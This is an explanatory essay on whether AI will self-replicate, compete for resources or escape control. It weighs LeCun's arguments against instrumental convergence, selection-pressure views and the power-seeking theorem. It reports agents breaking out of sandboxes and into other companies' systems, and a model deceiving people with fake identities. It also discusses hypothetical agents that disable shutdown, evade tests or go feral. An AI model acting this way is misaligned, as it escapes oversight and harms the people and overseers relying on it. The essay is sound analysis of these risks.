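# Claims that AI will not self-replicate, compete for resources or escape control

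## What is claimed, and by whom

Several prominent researchers hold that, however capable artificial intelligence becomes, it will not act on its own account, spread from machine to machine, fight people for resources or escape human control. The best-known version of this view comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. In 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he wrote on social media that AI systems would one day be more intelligent than humans in every domain, but that humans would remain the "apex species" because they would still set the agenda. He thinks people who expect otherwise confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate. He compared future AI to a brilliant employee who does not want the boss's job.

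The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, a news report on the post, also paraphrases LeCun as saying that nobody designs AI to fight for the same resources as humans, and that neither survival nor reproduction is AI's primary goal. He made the same point about competition in March 2024, when he said that AI systems are "not going to be a species that competes with us" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

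This position contains four predictions: AI systems will not act autonomously against our wishes, copy themselves, compete with us, or escape our control. Any one of them could be wrong even if the others were right. A program could copy itself onto a thousand machines because its owner told it to, as computer worms have done for decades, without competing with anyone. A trading company's system could outbid people for electricity for years while staying under the company's control.

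### How a language model becomes an agent

Most of the systems in dispute are large language models, programs that produce text. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* reproduces LeCun's account of how they are trained. Developers hide words in a text and have a neural network predict each missing word using only the words to its left. The next word is uncertain, so the network assigns a probability to every candidate. After each prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts the billions of numbers inside the network to make the right word more probable next time. After training, the program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next word.

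The adjusted numbers are the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Some companies keep their weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish them, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter these open-weight models. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* gives Meta's Llama and China's DeepSeek as examples.

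Predicting text does not by itself make a model good at finishing tasks, so developers add a further stage, reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times. A person or a scoring program marks each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make whatever the model did in the high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers choose the tasks and the scoring but do not write out the steps. If a shortcut nobody anticipated earns a high score, training strengthens it too.

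A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a system that carries out a series of actions towards a goal, a developer puts it inside a harness. This is ordinary software that gives the model a goal and a list of tools, runs each command the model writes on a real computer, feeds back the result and repeats until the job is done. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* describes how an agent with the right tools can read email, browse the web and write and run code with little human intervention. To test an agent without risk to anyone else, developers run it in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep it away from outside machines.

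### Four ways to read each claim

Someone who predicts that an AI system will not do something may mean that it cannot, that it has no motive to, that people will not build it to, or that people would stop it. LeCun has made all four arguments.

LeCun's argument that AI is unable to take over is about present systems. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software development, it mostly replays knowledge people have already accumulated (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* reports that he described language models as largely advanced information retrieval outside narrow domains. In 2023, he rated them below a cat, according to Business Insider's *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill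 humans* (2023). But LeCun himself expects AI to overtake people eventually, so its present inability is only temporary reassurance. His exception for software development also weakens the argument, because copying a model to another machine and getting out of a sandbox are both software tasks.

The argument from motive is meant to hold for longer. LeCun told Fridman that the desire to dominate has to be hardwired into an intelligent being. He said evolution hardwired it into humans, chimpanzees, baboons and wolves because they are social animals, but not into orangutans, which are nearly as clever as people and live mostly alone. LeCun and Anthony Zador had already argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that a machine with no evolutionary past has no survival instinct either. The standard objection is that a system might seek dominance as a means to some other goal, without any instinct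 for it. A commenter makes this objection in one line of *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, a discussion thread about the 2023 post.

In August 2025 LeCun proposed hardwiring AI systems so that they can act only towards objectives people give them, within guardrails, an approach he calls "objective-driven AI". TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"* quotes his post. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, the guardrails would include subservience to humans, empathy and many low-level rules, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. These systems would act in the world, unlike Tool AI, which only answers questions or does bounded tasks and has no goals of its own.

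LeCun is describing future systems, not the ones companies now sell. In his conversation with Fridman, he said of people who call language models uncontrollable that "they're right", and that objective-driven systems would be different. He expected those to take at least a decade to work properly. In Seoul he was more positive about language models and said that developers can fine-tune them not to give dangerous answers, though an agent that gives harmless answers may still take harmful actions.

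Finally, people might build a dangerous system and then stop it. LeCun grants that some AI may go rogue, but expects well-behaved systems to deal with it: "my smart AI police against your rogue AI". He thinks this will work because progress is gradual and spreads fast, so no single system gets far ahead of the others. His model for safety is the jet engine, which engineers made reliable over decades by correcting one fault after another, without a general theory of safe engines. He calls it ridiculous to suppose that a slightly wrong guardrail would kill everyone. Much of his argument depends on that claim, because people can correct faults one at a time only if they notice each fault and can still repair it.

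The table applies the four readings to each of the four predictions. The examples are illustrative, and no researcher defends all sixteen.

| Prediction | It is unable to | It has no motive to | People will not build it to | People would stop it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI will not act against our wishes | It loses track of any long plan without a person's help | It has no wishes of its own to set against ours | Developers train it to obey | An operator notices and shuts it down |
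| AI will not copy itself | It cannot break into a second machine and install its weights there | Having copies means nothing to it | No customer wants a program that spreads | Hosting companies find the copies and delete them |
| AI will not compete with us | It cannot earn money or rent computers | It needs neither land nor food nor status | Developers give it a fixed budget | Banks and data centres close its accounts |
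| AI will not escape control | It cannot find a way out of the sandbox | It has nothing to gain outside | Developers make obedience a guardrail | Defenders with their own AI hunt it down |

Evidence against the claims in one column may not refute those in the next. Capability is what a system can do when told to, and disposition is what it tends to do without being told to. If researchers tell a model to install itself on another computer and it succeeds, they learn that it can, but not whether it would ever have done so without the instruction. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on disposition in August 2026, when it announced that Anthropic's most advanced model had used fake identities to deceive real people, unprompted (Egan 2026, *Godfather of AI*).

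If a model copies itself without being told to, its developer can reply that it will train the tendency out of the next version, and a security team can reply that it would have caught the copies. Tests of the model alone will not show whether either reply is right, because both depend on what companies choose to build, how well they guard it, and whether anyone is watching.

Any one of the four claims made by LeCun's side would prevent the outcome if it held without exception, so a critic has to refute them all. But the claims are likely to weaken together. A more skilful system is both better able to escape and harder to stop. A model's lack of motive gives no protection once a person instructs it to act. And "people will not build it" has to be true of everyone, including anyone who downloads an open-weight model and alters it.

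### Who holds which reading now

LeCun, who has since left Meta and founded the company AMI Labs, still holds his position. In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he blamed leaky sandboxes for the summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, and called the break-ins "totally preventable".

Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning and professor emeritus at Berkeley who now works in Paris, reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that "superintelligence" is a science-fiction term. He also disputed the reasoning of Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and later won a Nobel Prize. By Jordan's account, Hinton thinks that science has worked out how the brain functions, that engineers can reproduce it in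 silicon and copy it at will, and that pooling what all the copies learn would produce exponential growth. Jordan finds none of these steps credible, so his doubt is mainly about what AI will be able to do.

Jordan explains the incidents in terms of engineering. He said that OpenAI ran "rather stupid experiments" in which it let agents do as they liked and encouraged them, and that it is science fiction to interpret the result as machines looking for a way to destroy humanity. He also expects more such episodes, so he is claiming only that agents getting out is no sign of hostile aims, not that they will stay where their developers put them.

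Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, argues that AI systems have no motives of their own, but she does not find this reassuring. *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*, in The Indian Express, reports a post in which she argued that an artifact has no purposes apart from the specification, incentives and testing regime its developers chose. When a system deceives its testers or acts to preserve itself, she takes that as evidence of inadequate safety work by the developer. She wants mandatory testing before release and liability for foreseeable harm. If she is right, the companies bear more responsibility for the behaviour, and it is as dangerous as it would be if the systems had motives.

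Other researchers express parts of the view. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who runs the start-up World Labs, objected to "doomerism" on a panel in Las Vegas in August 2026 and called AI a powerful tool that does harm when people use it badly. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", told Egan that the agents in the incidents were amoral, not evil, and were "just trying to complete their goals". He concluded that developers must teach AI to care about people, which suggests he does not think the absence of malice is enough.

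### Who disputes them

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, disputes the no-motive reading. Responding in July 2026 to the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, he wrote that AI agents are willing to cheat and deceive in pursuit of goals nobody intended. He added that controlled tests had shown this for months and that the break-in was a real-world case.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, agrees with LeCun that the agents at Hugging Face were doing what OpenAI had set them to do. In Russell's account, given at a conference in November 2026 and reported in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI asked the agents to do well in a cybersecurity exam, and they stole information from another company to do so. LeCun concludes that somebody should have built a better sandbox. Russell sees this as the problem itself, because the agents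 needed only a task and no hostile motive. He asks how people could keep power forever over entities far more powerful than themselves.

Russell also said that "significant loss of control events" are already happening. Whether they refute the fourth prediction depends on how loss of control is defined. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI defines it as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. A stricter definition requires that a system act outside anyone's control and that regaining control be very costly or impossible. An agent that leaves its sandbox for a few days and then loses its access does not meet the stricter definition, so anyone who cites the break-in against LeCun should say which definition they mean.

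Hinton disputes the idea that people would stop a rogue system. He told Egan that he does not believe humans can keep control of smarter systems just by outthinking them. On cyberattacks, he added that an attacker has to succeed only once while a defender has to succeed every time, which is also an objection to LeCun's AI police. He also warned that companies investing in AI have an interest in telling the public it will not go rogue. LeCun, by contrast, accused Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of hyping the dangers so that governments would outlaw open models and leave Amodei in control, in a November 2026 post that NDTV quotes.

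Some of the sharpest dissent comes from current and former employees of AI companies. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. He also wrote that his company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, or making a system far beyond human ability reliably pursue what people intend. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, helped to create the method of training chatbots on human ratings. In September 2026 he estimated a 15 per cent chance of catastrophic loss of control within three years, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde* (2026). In November he said that if the laboratories build as fast as they can and nobody intervenes, the odds that AI systems, rather than humans, end up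 deciding what happens on Earth are something like a coin toss. These estimates are personal judgements, and no one has a record of past cases to check them against.

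## The argument that machines never evolved a drive to survive

The claim that AI has no motive to take over depends on a view of where motives come from. In their 2019 article, LeCun and the neuroscientist Zador define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. The goal itself has to come from something other than intelligence, and in animals it came from natural selection, which built the urge to survive and breed into the nervous systems of even the simplest organisms. AI has no such history, so they argue that a machine can be intelligent without caring whether it survives, and that it will serve whatever goals people give it.

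LeCun and Zador's evidence comes from comparing males and females of intelligent species. Orangutans are solitary, and the females do not seek dominance, while the males fight only occasionally, over females. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, but the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Males and females of one species are presumably about equally intelligent, so intelligence cannot explain the difference. LeCun and Zador think testosterone explains it better.

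This is decent evidence about dominance, but not about survival. A female orangutan doesn't want to rule anyone, yet she will run from a predator and look for food. An AI system with her temperament might still resist shutdown.

Cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker made the same argument in *We're told to fear robots*, a 2018 Popular Science article adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*. He says people who fear a robot uprising confuse intelligence with motivation. Jet planes fly better than eagles, he notes, but nobody expects them to carry off cattle. In his account, humans combine reasoning with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources because natural selection, a competitive process, produced both. A designed mind could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that willingly cook themselves for people to eat. Pinker is right that such a mind is possible,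 but this doesn't show that today's training methods produce one.

Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm and later turned to neuroscience, gives an anatomical version of this argument in *A Thousand Brains* (2021). He argues that intelligence comes from the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which learns a model of the world, while the basic drives come from older parts of the brain. On his account, engineers who copy only the neocortex will get the intelligence without the drives.

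Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection gave animals their drives to survive, breed and dominate.
2. Intelligence neither contains those drives nor produces them.
3. AI did not come about through natural selection.
4. So AI lacks the drives unless someone adds them.

The conclusion follows only if natural selection alone produces such drives and nothing in AI development works like natural selection. Both assumptions are open to doubt. Critics also dispute step 2, arguing that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to keep operating, even without a survival instinct.

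### What models learn from human writing

LeCun and Zador published their article three years before ChatGPT appeared, when it was natural to picture an intelligent machine as something built from scratch. Language models instead learn by predicting text that people wrote, and people evolved a drive to survive. Novels, diaries and news reports are full of people who beg for their lives, hide from pursuers or lie to keep a job. To predict the next word of such a passage well, a model has to learn how someone under threat behaves. The training text also includes stories about machines that protect themselves. LeCun and Zador mention HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that turns on its crew to save itself, as a science-fiction cliché, but a large language model's training text probably includes a lot of writing about HAL.

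In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that models pick up behaviour this way and finds it reassuring. He thinks that when language models appear to deceive or blackmail someone, they are mostly continuing a story. He cites Séb Krier, who works at Google, as saying that a model placed in a scenario about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would write, just as it will write declarations of undying love in a romance novel.

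This may be a correct account of the model, but it is less reassuring than Boudry suggests. A declaration of love is only text, but when a model runs inside a harness, a computer carries out some of its text as commands. A model playing the part of an escaping AI may therefore actually escape if it has the access and the skill. In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that even the appearance of deception can be worrying, because AI systems can mimic the behaviour of deceptive people.

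Imitation does differ from an instinct such as an animal's fear of death, which is present in every situation. If a model is only imitating, its self-preserving behaviour should vary with the wording of the situation and fade when testers remove whatever makes it resemble a story about a rogue machine. Human writing also describes people who retire gladly or give their lives for others, and developers train their models further to act as a helpful assistant, so training on human text does not make a model try to preserve itself by default. But the model still learns a pattern of self-preserving behaviour from that text without anyone having to add it on purpose, whereas LeCun and Zador's argument traces such behaviour to natural selection alone.

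### What reinforcement learning rewards

Reinforcement learning could produce similar behaviour even without any story to imitate. Suppose developers train an agent on long jobs, and a scheduled program on its computer sometimes halts it partway through. If the agent happens to disable that program during an attempt, it is more likely to finish the job and score higher, so training reinforces the behaviour. The agent would learn to prevent its own shutdown although nobody chose survival as a goal. This hypothetical case requires that the agent can reach the halting program and that the score doesn't depend on what the agent did to it. If the training tasks never include interruptions, training doesn't directly reward the agent for avoiding them.

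Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, explains why this is still far from an animal's instinct. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, he points out that an organism that fails to survive does not pass on its patterns, so everything evolution gave animals had to serve survival and reproduction. Training has no such requirement, because developers select parameters, architectures and training procedures for how well they perform on tasks. A company can shut down a running copy of a model after every conversation without affecting the next version, because the weights are still on its servers.

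Boudry draws a similar distinction between two meanings of "goal". In evolved creatures, goals are drives that hold in every context and belong to a coherent self, while in digital systems they are narrow targets that depend on context. Digital systems have no desires beyond those people have programmed into them, and they do nothing unless someone asks them something.

"Programmed" describes an old chess program better than it describes a language model, which gets its habits from training. A model does sit idle until someone gives it work, but that is little comfort because people give agents work all the time. Drexler's argument does establish that training doesn't generally reward staying alive, but it doesn't rule out particular habits that happened to earn a high score.

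### Whether AI development meets the conditions for selection

Drexler's point is about training. Selection could still operate among finished models, as companies and users keep some and drop others. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that it already does. He uses three conditions formulated by the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. The conditions don't require genes, so they can apply to software.

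| Case | Variation | Inheritance | Difference in reproduction | Who chooses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models that companies retrain | Developers try different data, designs and training methods | New versions start from old weights or reuse old data and methods | The company develops some versions further and drops others | Developers, mostly through tests |
| Models that customers choose | Rival companies sell different models | Companies build on what sells and imitate their rivals | Popular models get more users and more successors | Buyers, going by price and by what they can see |
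| Models that users copy | Users alter open-weight models for their own purposes | Each copy carries over the weights | People download and adapt some versions far more than others | Many separate users |

AI development meets the conditions for selection in all three cases. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept this but argue that the conditions are minimal and that selection can be weak even where they hold. Selection needs copying that is accurate but not perfect. Most computer viruses, for example, reproduce without varying, so there are few differences to select between. AI companies also borrow ideas from one another, which mixes the lines of descent, and engineers redesign systems in large leaps instead of the small steps typical of biological evolution.

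Hendrycks thinks inheritance can be quite loose. He relies on the Price equation, which describes how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next and requires only that successors resemble their predecessors. Its standard form is:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w · Δz) / w̄

Here z is how much of the trait an individual has, w is how many successors it leaves, and a bar marks an average. The first term is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. The second measures how much successors differ from the individuals they came from.

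An invented example shows why both terms matter. Suppose half of all agents in use are hard to switch off, and that these leave an average of 1.2 successors each, while the others leave 0.8. If successors are exact copies, the share of hard-to-switch-off agents rises from 50 to 60 per cent in one generation. Now suppose developers train the trait out of a quarter of the successors that would have inherited it. The first term is still +0.1, but the second is now −0.15, so the share falls from 50 to 45 per cent. An unwanted trait can therefore become less common even when agents that have it leave more successors, if developers notice and correct it quickly enough.

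### Hendrycks's argument that selection will favour selfish AI

Hendrycks expects competition to overwhelm such corrections. He argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development, so the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. By "selfish" he means that an agent spreads at the expense of others, whatever its intentions. Cuckoos, for example, trick other birds into raising their young without planning to.

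He gives two examples of how this could happen among companies. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break the law, so a company that uses it may beat a more scrupulous rival. And if one agent is easy to deactivate while another has become part of a company's daily operations, the company is more likely to deactivate the first. A developer who builds a well-behaved system does not solve the problem, because others will build less scrupulous systems that outcompete it. He adds that once AI systems develop their successors, many generations could pass within minutes.

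Hendrycks argues that competition already erodes safety, and as evidence he compares Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, with later systems. Engineers could inspect Deep Blue's rules. The later systems learned for themselves, and developers accepted that they were harder to understand in exchange for greater capability.

He defines selfishness so broadly that the conclusion is less alarming than it sounds. In many cases, he counts an AI system as selfish when it takes over a task and leaves someone jobless. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, even counts systems that help people develop more intelligent but less interpretable AI. A system could be selfish in these ways without hiding from its owner or resisting shutdown.

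One of Hendrycks's own examples also weakens his argument. He describes web browsers as an evolving population and notes that Microsoft prevented users from removing Internet Explorer and that some websites would not work without it. Being hard to remove helped Internet Explorer for a while, but people still abandoned it for better browsers, and Microsoft issued its last version in 2022.

### Breeding by people

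Boudry and Friederich's main objection is that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's three conditions are met both in the wild and in dog breeding. Selection tends to produce selfishness in the wild, where nobody chooses which animals breed, but in dog breeding the result depends on what the breeder wants. People have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient, and they often kill aggressive dogs or keep them from breeding, so selection favours the opposite of selfishness.

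By their criterion, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction, and they think AI clearly qualifies. People decide which AI systems to develop and release, and try to weed out those that show signs of deceit or power-seeking. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself.

Boudry and Friederich also don't think commercial competition has to undo this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics predicted competition would erode its standards.

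Aviation is a favourable comparison, though, because a crash is hard to hide and harms the airline's own customers. A company that buys an AI agent may not notice a dangerous habit, and the harm may fall on other people. Boudry and Friederich also acknowledge that general-purpose AI can go wrong in far more ways than a reactor, and that its developers understand much less about how it works. They reply that breeders have always worked with limited understanding. Before modern genetics, people bred crops without knowing how inheritance worked, and some of their potatoes turned out poisonous.

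This reply supports a narrower claim than LeCun's. AI bred by people need not be selfish, but it can still be dangerous. An army that selects the most lethal systems is also breeding AI, and Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe".

### When the comparison with breeding fails

Some people will select for traits that harm others. The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels wrote a 2026 paper on "evolvable AI", whose abstract appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they argue that even if AI companies select for docility, platforms may later select for engagement or for evading filters, and adversaries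 may select for skill at attack. Boudry replies that people are still doing the breeding, as tobacco companies did when they made cigarettes addictive, and that many breeders with different tastes are unlikely to converge on one selfish type. He is right that people are to blame, but a program selected to evade filters could still harm the people who rely on those filters.

The comparison also weakens if people cannot see the trait they want to remove. An AI system that understands how developers test it might behave well only during tests. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would already have to be selfish to hide its selfishness, so the argument is circular. Their reply works only if selection is the only possible source of selfishness. A system could first pick up the tendency from human writing or reinforcement learning. Testing would then remove the versions that show it and leave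 both the harmless versions and those that conceal it.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that developers can judge increasingly complex systems only by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders managed for millennia with outward behaviour alone. But an AI system, unlike a dog, might work out what it is being tested for.

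In their first paper, Müller and his colleagues argued that people breed animals for traits such as milk and fur but select AI for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets people control animals. Boudry responds that chess programs now far outplay every grandmaster and are no harder to control than before. This does show that a system can gain skill without gaining ambition, but it is weaker evidence about agents that can browse the web and run commands, because a chess program can only choose moves.

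People might also let AI do the selecting. Boudry describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system in which a language model writes new versions of coding agents and test results determine which ones produce successors. People set those tests, so he counts it as breeding. Boudry and Friederich also suggest that advanced AI could plan its own evolution by its own criteria. They correctly say this would not be blind selection, but it would not be domestication by people either, so their reason for expecting docility would no longer apply.

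The argument would fail most clearly if copies of AI systems spread without anyone choosing them. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral" and agree with Hendrycks that it could be gravely dangerous. Tierra, an artificial-life program that Boudry describes, shows that blind selection works in software. In Tierra, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time inside a closed environment. Over many generations, they have produced parasites, deception and arms races, though nobody gave them a survival instinct.

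Replication tests address whether AI systems can already copy themselves well enough to start such a process. The copies would also have to vary and pass on their differences. If they did, attempts to wipe them out could make matters worse. Müller and his colleagues compare this to antibiotic resistance, because any measure that kills most but not all of the copies leaves the ones best at evading it. Boudry thinks AI systems will plausibly go feral at some point and that it would then be very hard to eliminate them completely. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he gives smallpox as a rare example of successful eradication, and it is still the only human disease that people have eradicated.

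He nevertheless expects a long arms race that neither side finally wins. Computer viruses and antivirus software have been in such a race for decades without truly catastrophic results, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But computer viruses are limited evidence, since by Boudry and Friederich's own account most of them do not vary and so hardly evolve. A reader commenting under Boudry's essay makes a better case for optimism. Feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from animals that people bred. Feral AI would likewise start from systems that people had trained to be helpful, and might take many generations to lose that training. It is unclear how many years that would take, because nobody knows how long each generation would last.

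Regulators would need a way to recognise the change before it was complete. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that the line between breeder and ecosystem is hard to enforce without measurable thresholds. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine both the model's own abilities and the whole system around it, including that system's capacity for replication and heredity.

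## The argument that almost any goal makes survival and resources useful

LeCun and Zador assume that a machine will care about staying in operation only if something gives it that drive. Their critics reply that a goal is enough, because an agent that has the goal of finishing a task has a reason to stay on until the task is done, even if it places no value on its own existence. Staying on is then an instrumental goal, one the agent pursues because it helps to reach another goal, rather than a final goal, which it pursues for its own sake.

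The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known form in 2012. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Self-preservation is the obvious candidate because, in Stuart Russell's example, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

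*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists other things that this literature proposes as useful for almost any final goal. Money, computing power, information and greater intelligence help with most tasks. An agent also has a reason to stop people from changing its final goal. Bostrom's stock example is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If someone reprograms it to make as few as possible, the world will probably end up with fewer paperclips, so preventing the change serves its current goal.

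### The 2019 debate

In September 2019, LeCun and Zador defended their article against this objection in an online discussion with Russell, Bengio and others. In Russell's minimal example, a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button, however small the chance of interruption.

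Suppose fetching the coffee is worth 1 to a robot, and there is a 1 per cent chance that a human will stop it. The robot can remove that chance by pressing a button. Leaving the human alone has an expected value of 0.99 and pressing the button has a value of 1, so the robot presses it, even though it has no hatred, ambition or survival instinct.

LeCun did not dispute the mathematics. He thought the case would arise only in a fantasy world where engineers were clever enough to build a superintelligent machine yet stupid enough to give it a moronic objective with no safeguards. In the coffee example, a designer could subtract 10 from the robot's reward for pressing the button. Pressing it would then be worth −9, so the robot would leave the human alone. LeCun compared omitting such a penalty to building a car without brakes. He added that the robot's incentive to preserve itself disappears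 once it has delivered the coffee, and that a machine built specifically to stop a rogue one would win if it had similar computing power.

Zador objected that attacking people is a poor strategy for any robot that is not omnipotent, because the people would fight back. He said an omnipotent robot would have endless alternatives, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid. His reply matters because an agent can escape control without hurting anyone.

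LeCun also used his orangutan example to argue that instrumental goals are much weaker drives than hardwired ones. If they were equally strong, he reasoned, orangutans would seek dominance too. But an animal's temperament does not show how strongly a machine trained to reach a goal would pursue whatever helps it reach that goal.

Russell said that Facebook's system for choosing posts had once maximised clicks, which turned out to be the wrong objective. He argued that the company had therefore done what LeCun said only a very stupid designer would do. LeCun found this unremarkable, because Facebook had noticed the side effects and changed the objective.

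By the end, LeCun had accepted that designers cannot foresee every consequence of an objective, so they must be able to change it. Zador agreed that aligning machines with human values is important and unsolved. Bengio granted that people can shape a machine's objective far more directly than another person's, but he was not sure this would be enough. Russell's argument covered only machines that pursue a fixed, known objective, and he wanted researchers to stop building those. He proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want and avoid disturbing things whose value is unclear.

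They still disagreed about the risk of building a powerful system whose bad objective people could not change in time. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk to humanity's survival. LeCun's remedy also depends on the machine letting people change its objective, and according to Bostrom's argument, a capable agent has a reason to prevent that.

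LeCun also said that essentially no AI system was autonomous, because developers trained each one in advance and it then carried out its task without regard to the objective. Language models still mostly do not learn from rewards while in use, but his claim is less accurate now because developers can use a harness to give a model a goal and let it work out how to reach it.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

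Russell's robot is a single case with a single reward, but testing Bostrom's thesis requires some way of counting a wide range of goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) gave the first formal treatment of what optimal agents tend to do. They cite LeCun and Zador among those who suspect that fears of power-seeking come from treating machines like people, and they set out to show that a tendency to seek power can come from the structure of the environment instead.

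The model is a Markov decision process with finite sets of states and actions, and fixed probabilities for where each action leads. A reward function, which gives each state a number, represents the agent's goal. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy yields the most reward. A reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, where γ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1.

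Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state, they work out the best total the agent could earn from there under each reward function, and average the results:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get from state s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot control where it already is. E is the average over reward functions, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

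The theorem rests on a symmetry. Suppose that going right gives the agent the same options as going left, except that the states have different names, and perhaps some extra options. In the paper's terms, the right-hand options contain a copy of the left-hand ones. If a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards of the matching states produces another reward function that makes right better. Each reward function that favours left is therefore paired with one that favours right, so those favouring left cannot be a majority.

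Turner and colleagues define "most reward functions" by taking a reward function and considering every way of rearranging its numbers among the states. They prove that, when the symmetry holds, the choice that keeps more options open is optimal for at least as many of these rearrangements as the alternative is. The result holds at every discount rate, subject to some conditions on which states the agent can reach later.

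Exact copies are rare in complicated environments, but the paper also has a result that applies more widely. Agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited time tend not to end up in any one given final state. Shutdown is usually a single state with no exit, so these agents tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, a player about to meet a ghost can die at once or stay alive and reach thousands of other situations. Most reward functions favour staying alive, although hardly any of them resemble the game's own score.

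### A worked example

Suppose an agent can either let itself be switched off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and reach any of three others. Its reward depends only on the final state. The four states' rewards are drawn independently, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.

Each of the four states is equally likely to have the highest reward. Three of them require the agent to stay on, so staying on is optimal with probability 3/4.

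An agent that is off gets the reward of that one state, which averages 1/2, so its power is 1/2. An agent that is on can pick the best of three states, and the highest of k such rewards averages k/(k + 1), so its power is 3/4. With 99 reachable states instead of three, staying on would be optimal 99 per cent of the time.

These figures assume a goal picked at random, but developers do not pick goals at random. Suppose that training fixes the reward of the off state at 0.9 and leaves the rewards of the other three states unchanged. Shutdown is then optimal whenever the other three rewards all fall below 0.9, which happens with probability 0.9³, or about 73 per cent, and staying on is optimal in the remaining 27 per cent of cases. The power of being off rises to 0.9 while the power of being on stays at 3/4, so training has reversed both results.

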